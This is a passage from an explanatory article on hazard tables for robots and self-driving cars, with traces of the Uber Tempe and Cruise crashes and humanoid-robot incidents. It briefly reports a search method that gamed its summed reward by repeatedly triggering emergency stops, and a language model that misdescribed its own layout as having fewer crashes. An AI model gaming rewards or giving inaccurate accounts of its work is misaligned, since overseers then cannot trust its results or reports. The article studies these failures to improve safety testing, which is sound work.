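The version with the added-up reward also scored without causing a collision, by having the virtual worker step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, move away until the robot restarted, and repeat. The researchers solved this by rewarding only the single most dangerous moment of each attempt. In one situation, this cut the average computing time from almost 78 hours to 35. Repeated stopping should also have a row in the delivery robot's table, because a child on the ward could discover the same trick.

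The simulator gave the controller the worker's exact position and heading, so the search could not find perception faults. To find the trolley row's main cause this way, a team would have to simulate the cameras and run the real detector on their images, or at least use a simulated detector that misses people in realistic patterns.

### Scenarios written by language models

More recent work uses language models to invent the situations. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested a learned navigation policy that had to visit numbered tiles in the right order without hitting obstacles. Their system, which ran entirely on a laptop, used one language model to write the layouts and another to criticise them, because a single model had approved its own work too readily. If the robot did badly in a layout, the first model wrote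 similar ones; otherwise, it tried something different.

Each method produced 512 layouts, and the robot attempted each one 50 times. It succeeded in roughly 80% of attempts in random layouts and less often in layouts generated by the language models. In the worst layout, with obstacles crowded around the starting point, it had 89 collisions in 50 attempts. The model wrote in its description of that layout that a revision had reduced the number of crashes, so there is good reason to trust the simulator's results over the description.

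The written descriptions are still useful because Hodge and colleagues can group the failures by theme and look for the conditions that trigger them. A phrase such as "crowded around the starting point" could go almost directly into the cause column. But the obstacles in this test stood still, while the most important obstacles on a hospital ward are people walking.

### Language models as analysts

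Language models can also draft the table itself, which is useful because even a small system can produce many entries. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a system with five components and 20 control actions that could generate 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios.

Hazard tables drafted by language models contain many bad rows. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid, and most of the safeguards they proposed were procedures. Siddique cites two earlier studies with somewhat better results. In one, 64% of responses contained something useful, and in the other, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions.

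Models can also report hazards that don't exist. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) tested GPT-4o on scenes of robots at work. GPT-4o identified every hazard involving people, but was right about only 44% of the scenes without a hazard. In one harmless scene, it initially predicted a fire in 88 of 100 trials.

Wu and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison with experts. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, a description of a driving situation and had them write and then rate the hazard. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the hazard, mainly because the models left out critical details of the situation. The paper nevertheless describes hazard writing as the models' stronger side.

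The ratings were poor too. The best model matched the experts' final risk level in 53% of cases. Models also rated some hazards as needing no special safety measures when experts had rated them A, B or C. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the rate of this error from 14.9% to 41.0%. A team that used those ratings to decide what to fix would have ignored two in five of the hazards that mattered. Newer models may do better, but a team should test them on rows its own experts have already rated.

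Combined causes are another weak point. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five older models on sensor readings. The models were nearly perfect when one reading exceeded its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high yet still within their limits. The delivery robot's late detector and worn brakes are a hazard of this kind, because each is tolerable alone.

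How people use the model also matters, and a checklist works better than a single request to list hazards. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that such a request often gives inconsistent output that is hard to trace. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that models were effective at working through the ways a control action can go wrong, one at a time. In an early case study, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention, but concluded that with careful design it might outperform human experts.

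### Why the analyst should go first

Siddique's main worry is that a draft influences its reviewers in three ways, and that these effects multiply. Reviewers tend to think in the draft's categories, spend their time checking its rows instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed.

Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50% (all figures are illustrative). If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. Now suppose the engineer reads the draft first, and each of the three effects cuts the share the engineer finds by a fifth. That share falls to 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 36%, and the combined result is 68%, slightly less than the 70% the engineer would have found without the model.

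This is a theory, and Siddique has not measured how large the effects are in safety analysis. Still, it is easy for the engineers to write their rows first and then ask the model what is missing, which is the remedy. They should also save the prompt, the model version and the output. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to such a tool, lists unlogged requests and silent changes of model version among its hazards.

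### Signs of a poor table

Some weaknesses are visible without repeating the analysis.

| Sign | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every cause reads "software error" | The team stopped once it had named the part | Ask what the robot believed, what it chose and what its body did |
| No row has two causes | The team analysed each component separately | Recalculate the stopping distance with two small faults at once |
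| No row has changed since the last retraining | Nobody has linked the rows to software versions | Reopen every row whose cause involves the retrained network |
| Every countermeasure is a warning or a procedure | The team treated the design as fixed | Look for a change to the robot that removes the cause |
| Only the robot's users get hurt | The team considered only the task | Go through the list of people in the operational domain |
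| No cause is marked "unconfirmed" | The team recorded guesses as facts | Ask for the log or test behind each cause |

Even a careful table can show some of these signs. Most rows in the mammography study list several causes as alternatives, so a reader cannot tell whether any two are dangerous only together. One row gives "misclassification" as a cause of detecting the wrong posture, which repeats the deviation. Training data is not listed as a cause of any of the study's 77 SHARD deviations, although the robot has to recognise postures and spoken commands.

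A row can stay the same after a review, for example if the team tests the delivery robot's new detector and finds that it still misses people behind the linen trolley. Each row should therefore include the date of its last review and the version of the network that the team tested, so that readers can tell whether an unchanged row has been checked.

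## Tracing real accidents back through the table

After an accident, investigators can read a hazard table from right to left. They start with the injury, work out what the robot did and which part was responsible, and ask whether a table written beforehand would have had a row for it. Two accidents with self-driving cars suit this well because investigators published records of them down to fractions of a second. Much less is public about a third accident, in which a humanoid robot kicked a child.

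The tracing has four steps:

1. Write down the harm and the contact that caused it.
2. Rebuild the timeline. For each moment, record the true scene, what the software registered and what it chose.
3. Find the last moment when the vehicle could still have avoided the harm. Apply the three sorting questions about belief, choice and execution there and at every later step.
4. For each fault, name the step and guide word that would have led to the row, using only what the designers could have known at the time.

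### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software and an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk at that point.

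The sensors first detected the woman when she was more than 100 m away.

| Time before impact | What the software registered | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle | Not into the car's path | Kept its speed of 44 mph |
| 5.2 s | An unknown object | Nowhere | Kept its speed |
| 4.2–2.7 s | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Kept its speed |
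| 2.6–2.5 s | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object partly in its lane | Nowhere | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle | Into the car's path | Held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 s | A bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | – | – | The operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

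The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It gave vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. None of these predictions had the woman crossing the road. The software could predict a crossing for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

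Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the last chance to stop within those limits at about 2.2 s before impact. At that moment the software had registered a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so keeping speed was reasonable. The planner received this prediction as part of its input, so the fault was in perception. The later plan to steer round a stationary object was also reasonable given the planner's input, so it does not count as a second fault.

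By 1.2 s before impact, the software had correctly detected something in the car's path, and the faults that followed were in planning. It held back the brakes for a second, a delay its engineers had added because they worried about violent braking for false alarms. It did not alert the operator during that second. It then planned only a gentle slowdown, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften a collision.

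Removing only the one-second wait, with the braking still building up gradually, would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 m/s² straight away would have lowered it to about 18 mph. Both estimates leave out any further steps she might have taken out of the way.

There is no sign of a control fault. The software reported no sensor or system failures, and the NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor.

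Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in emergencies. Six seconds before impact, she looked down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, and she looked up about one second before impact. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening looking down at the console. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

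The Volvo's own emergency braking, a second safeguard, was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the actual car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could protect pedestrians.

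| What went wrong | Type | What could have led to the row |
|---|---|---|
| The software kept changing the woman's class and never settled on "pedestrian" | Perception | "Intermittent" and "other than", applied to an object's class |
| Each change erased her previous positions, so the software did not predict that she would cross | Perception | "No", applied to an object's direction of travel |
| The software waited a second before acting on an imminent collision | Planning | "Late", applied to braking |
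| It did not brake hard once a collision was unavoidable | Planning | "Omission", applied to braking |
| The operator was looking down | Failed safeguard | "No", applied to "the operator watches the road" |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Removed safeguard | A new analysis after the design change |

### Whether Uber could have written those rows

The first row required little foresight. Uber tested on city streets by day and night and could not stop people from crossing them, so the operational domain should have included people crossing at any point. According to the NTSB, however, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

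The second row is harder to find because nobody watching the car from outside could tell that a change of class erased an object's history. An analyst would have had to trace information from one component to the next and ask what the prediction software does when an object's class keeps changing.

Uber's engineers had deliberately chosen the behaviour described in the planning rows, so they only had to write the possible harm beside it. The NTSB found that Uber did not adequately manage an "anticipated" risk, which points to a weak process more than to a lack of imagination.

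Experience on the route, which Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, would not have made up for this. By the usual calculation for failure-free trials, 50,000 trips without a death rule out only a death rate above about one in 17,000 trips. Few of those trips can have included someone walking across the road in the dark.

After the accident, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake hard even when braking would only make a collision less severe. Uber said the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is evidence only about these rows of the table, because Uber's engineers already knew which accident the new version had to handle.

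### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi's operator, Cruise, published a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

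A comment from Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that the review is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the review's timelines with those from a legal investigation and reaches more critical conclusions.

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk; the taxi is accelerating and has reached 5.5 mph |
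| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane; the taxi is at 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 s | The taxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane; the taxi is 6.55 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
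| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | It registers that its wheels are not turning together and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the review's own figures. At that moment the taxi was about 23 m from the point of impact and travelling at 17.6 mph. If it had braked moderately, at 4 m/s², after a one-second delay, it would have stopped about 7 m short of that point.

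She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 s before impact, and Exponent calculated that the brake command had to come no later than 0.78 s before impact for the taxi to stop in time. Koopman argues that the taxi could have stopped even if it had reacted only when she entered its lane, but that would have left no time to detect her. A slightly later command could still have made the collision less severe.

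The best opportunity therefore came earlier. The taxi had predicted paths for both the woman and the Nissan, and these were consistent with the two colliding. But the planning software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way. This was a planning fault, because the software had the information and did not use it.

### How the taxi came to drag her

After the impact, the taxi could either make an emergency stop or pull over. Its collision software used object tracking from just before the impact, when only the woman's raised leg was in view of the relevant laser scanners. The software located her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was designed to pull over.

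The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. But the stored map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software determined that the taxi still had to move. Correcting either the impact location or the map would probably have kept the taxi still. These two faults therefore belong in one row of a hazard table, marked "combined", although the list below separates them to show each one.

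Cruise's review gives the software's error about the impact location as the root cause of the second movement. There is a good case for adding a planning fault, because moving off would have been unsafe even if the woman had been beside the taxi, as the software had concluded. The collision software treated everything the taxi hit, apart from motor vehicles and other large objects, as a possible person, and it still moved the taxi off.

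| What went wrong | Type | What could have led to the row |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi sped up while the woman was crossing its lane | Planning, without harm at that moment | "Commission", applied to accelerating near a crosswalk |
| The software did not consider that the Nissan might hit her | Planning | "Part of", applied to the check for possible collisions |
| It lost track of her and braked only 0.53 s after she landed in its lane | Perception | "Intermittent" and "late", applied to a person's position |
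| It located her beside the taxi | Perception | "Other than", applied to the place of impact |
| The map had the edge of the lane wrong | Perception | "Other than", applied to the taxi's place on the road |
| The taxi moved off without checking for a person underneath | Planning | An unsafe control action: "pull over" given after hitting a possible person |
| A side camera showed her legs, but the software did not track them | Perception | "No", applied to a person under the car |

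The first row is debatable. The software predicted that the woman would have left the lane by the time the taxi arrived, and she had. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and slow down. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also looked beyond the dragging. Its *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) is part of an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general.

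The hazards in these rows can all arise without a broken part, and Exponent identified no hardware or software faults that contributed to the accident. Remote assistance could not have prevented the second movement, because the contractors connected after the taxi had started pulling over.

According to Koopman, Cruise employees called tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The row for the dragging can leave out the second car, the red signal and the woman thrown sideways, the details that make this reaction understandable. It needs only a use case for what the taxi does after a collision, and the question of when pulling over would be dangerous. Pulling over was itself a countermeasure, intended to get a stopped taxi out of traffic, so it should have had its own analysis.

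### A humanoid robot kicks a child

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) reports that children were standing close to the robot without clear barriers and that, according to his mother, the boy was not seriously harmed. It also reports that the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and that the cause has not been established.

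Little evidence supports the widely repeated claim that the robot was working as intended. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributes the claim to engineers in its subheading but names no engineer and gives no source. The boy's parents said that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026). Lim (2026) writes in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that such shows use programmed moves and that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick.

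Several explanations fit these reports.

| Explanation | Type | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot performed a fixed routine and had no function for detecting people | No fault in the robot | The program and the robot's settings |
| A member of staff triggered the kick | Operator error | The remote control's log |
| The robot was meant to detect people and missed the boy | Perception | Camera images and the detector's output |
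| The robot detected the boy and kicked anyway | Planning | The detector's output and the chosen movement |
| The leg swung further than the program specified | Control | Commanded and measured joint angles |

The first explanation shows how a hazard can exist without a fault. A robot that kicks at the programmed moment, height and speed is working "as intended", with no departure from its specification. The kick is still a potential source of harm, and it becomes dangerous when a child at the show stands within reach.

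This row would have been easy to write beforehand. The operational domain of an amusement park show includes children, and combining "a child leans in" with "the robot performs a spinning kick" gives the row. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports calls for buffer zones, a countermeasure that applies whatever the explanation for the accident. If the leg reaches 0.7 m, the robot drifts up to 1 m during its routine and a child can lean 0.5 m over a rope, the rope has to be more than 2.2 m from the robot's starting point (all figures are illustrative). A robot that might fall or walk away needs more room.

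The press reports do not give enough data to rate the harm. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, while Prada quotes a joint torque of more than 100 newton metres. Lim's figure may be the torque with the wrong unit. Neither figure gives the force on the boy's stomach, which depends on the speed and mass of the moving leg.

The same kind of accident has caused worse injuries. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), from August, describes a Unitree robot that kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Hubei. She lost four teeth. In March, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a dancing robot hit a child in the face at a shopping mall and continued its routine. That summary, which an AI system generated from press reports, attributes the accident partly to an "AI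 malfunction", but continuing the routine was not a malfunction if the robot had no function for detecting people.

Conversely, a case from Xi'an in April involved a fault but no injury. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) describes a dancing humanoid that unexpectedly hugged a student, reportedly because of signal interference. A list of robot failures would include the hug but could leave out the kick in Xinjiang.

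### The 126-event humanoid dataset

Individual accidents do not show which rows matter most often. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* addresses this question for humanoids with 126 events and 241 precursors (warning signs such as a slipping foot or a delayed command). Falls onto people make up 14.3% of the events, and motion caused by perception errors makes up 10.3%. In about 73% of the accidents, at least two precursors overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

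The precursors fall into six groups: motion and balance (29%), manipulation (23%), perception (18%), human behaviour (15%), navigation (9%) and system faults such as delays (6%). The study concludes that most humanoid risks come from instability and poor grip rather than from perception or control faults.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The events come from 48 research papers, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos. These add up to 126, which suggests one event per source. Researchers write about failures that interest them, and people are more likely to film a robot falling over than one misjudging a distance. Videos also show an unstable robot swaying, but rarely show what a detector missed. The two people who labelled the events agreed closely, but both worked from this selective material, and one of them was the study's author.

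The twelve accident types also mix causes with outcomes, so it helps to regroup them.

| What the label describes | Types | Events |
|---|---|---|
| A harm or physical outcome | Fall onto human; arm or torso strike; leg swing contact; crush or pinch; dropped object; startle reaction; tool-related harm | 83 |
| A cause | Perception-error motion; control or power fault | 20 |
| A circumstance | Navigation conflict; unstable co-carrying; stop or restart mishap | 23 |

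Only 20 of the 126 events are labelled by cause. A robot that fails to detect a person and hits them with its arm could count as an arm strike or as perception-error motion. From the labels alone, perception errors could have started between 13 events (10%) and 119 (94%), which is every event except the seven labelled as control or power faults.

The 73% figure is also easy to misread. It is the share of accidents that had overlapping precursors, but a robot's designers need to know how often overlapping precursors lead to an accident. Suppose a robot makes 100,000 handovers and has 100 accidents, 73 of which follow overlapping precursors (all figures are illustrative). If precursors overlap in 5,000 handovers, 1.5% of those handovers end in an accident. If they overlap in 50,000, only 0.15% do. The dataset contains no uneventful handovers, so designers cannot use it to calculate this rate.

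The study nevertheless uses a formula that gives an accident probability of 46% with two precursors and 81% with three. These values come from parameters chosen to demonstrate the method, and the study includes no claim that experiments validated them.

The dataset could also miss accidents like the one in Xinjiang. It counts only departures from normal behaviour as precursors, but a robot that correctly performs a programmed kick is behaving normally, and the only warning sign would be the child moving closer.

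### Shares of failures by subsystem

The best-known early attempt to divide self-driving car failures among subsystems is a 2018 analysis by Banerjee and others. They used reports from companies testing in California, which had to record disengagements, when the software gave up control or the test driver took over. They attributed 64% of 5,328 disengagements to the machine learning system, which in their analysis included perception and planning.

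This supports giving learned components many rows, but it does not measure how often they cause harm. A disengagement happens only if someone or something notices a problem. On the Tempe trip, the software handed over control about 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator took the wheel again 0.02 s before impact. A simple count would give these two events equal weight. If the woman had walked a little faster and the car had just missed her, the most dangerous moment of the trip might not have appeared in the count.

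Crash records have a different bias because they leave out faults that have not yet caused a crash. NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, Uber's car was the striking vehicle in two, and pedestrians vandalised a stationary car in the other two. The faults that mattered in Tempe could have been present on thousands of trips without causing a crash, so someone relying on these records could have concluded that Uber's main problem was other drivers.

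First reports can also leave out the most important event. Early news stories about the San Francisco accident blamed only the taxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise corrected this but did not tell journalists about the dragging. Its communications staff, who did not yet know about it, drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. Anyone compiling a database from the early coverage would have recorded one collision and missed the row for moving off with a person underneath.

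Even with complete records, the shares depend on the counting rule.

| Rule for choosing one cause per accident | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause or party most at fault, according to the authorities | The operator | The Nissan's driver |
| Earliest fault in the software | Perception | Planning |
| Last fault in the software before the vehicle finally stopped | Planning | Perception |

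Perception accounts for none of the accidents under the first rule and half under each of the others, though the accident is different each time. It also accounts for 6 of the 13 rows in the two fault tables, or 46%. These figures are all correct, but a hospital could not use any of them to estimate how often its own robot's detector will cause harm.

### Keeping hindsight out of the trace

Once investigators know how an accident ended, the relevant warning signs stand out. Koopman lists several that the taxi could have acted on, such as the pedestrian stopping in a traffic lane. But a taxi in a busy city probably encounters people stopping between lanes every day, and nearly all of them reach the pavement safely. Uber added its one-second wait to address the opposite problem, software that detected emergencies where there were none.

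To test a proposed countermeasure fairly, the team should run it on uneventful recordings as well as on the accident. If slowing down whenever someone stops in the next lane would have prevented one collision and caused 200 harmless slowdowns, the team can weigh the collision against the slowdowns. If it would have caused 200 emergency stops in front of other traffic, the rule needs more work.

For the last step of the trace, it helps to give the use-case description to analysts who have not heard about the accident. If they write the row for the accident, it was foreseeable with that method. If they don't, the team should find out what the description left out, because other rows may be missing for the same reason.

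The accidents also suggest two rows for the delivery robot. If the manufacturer adds a tracker, intermittent detections might keep restarting it, so that it never registers that a patient is walking towards the robot's path. If the robot can start driving again once its bumper has sprung back, it could move off with someone's hand under its cabinet. A simple countermeasure for the second row is to keep the robot still after any contact until a member of staff has looked underneath and released it.
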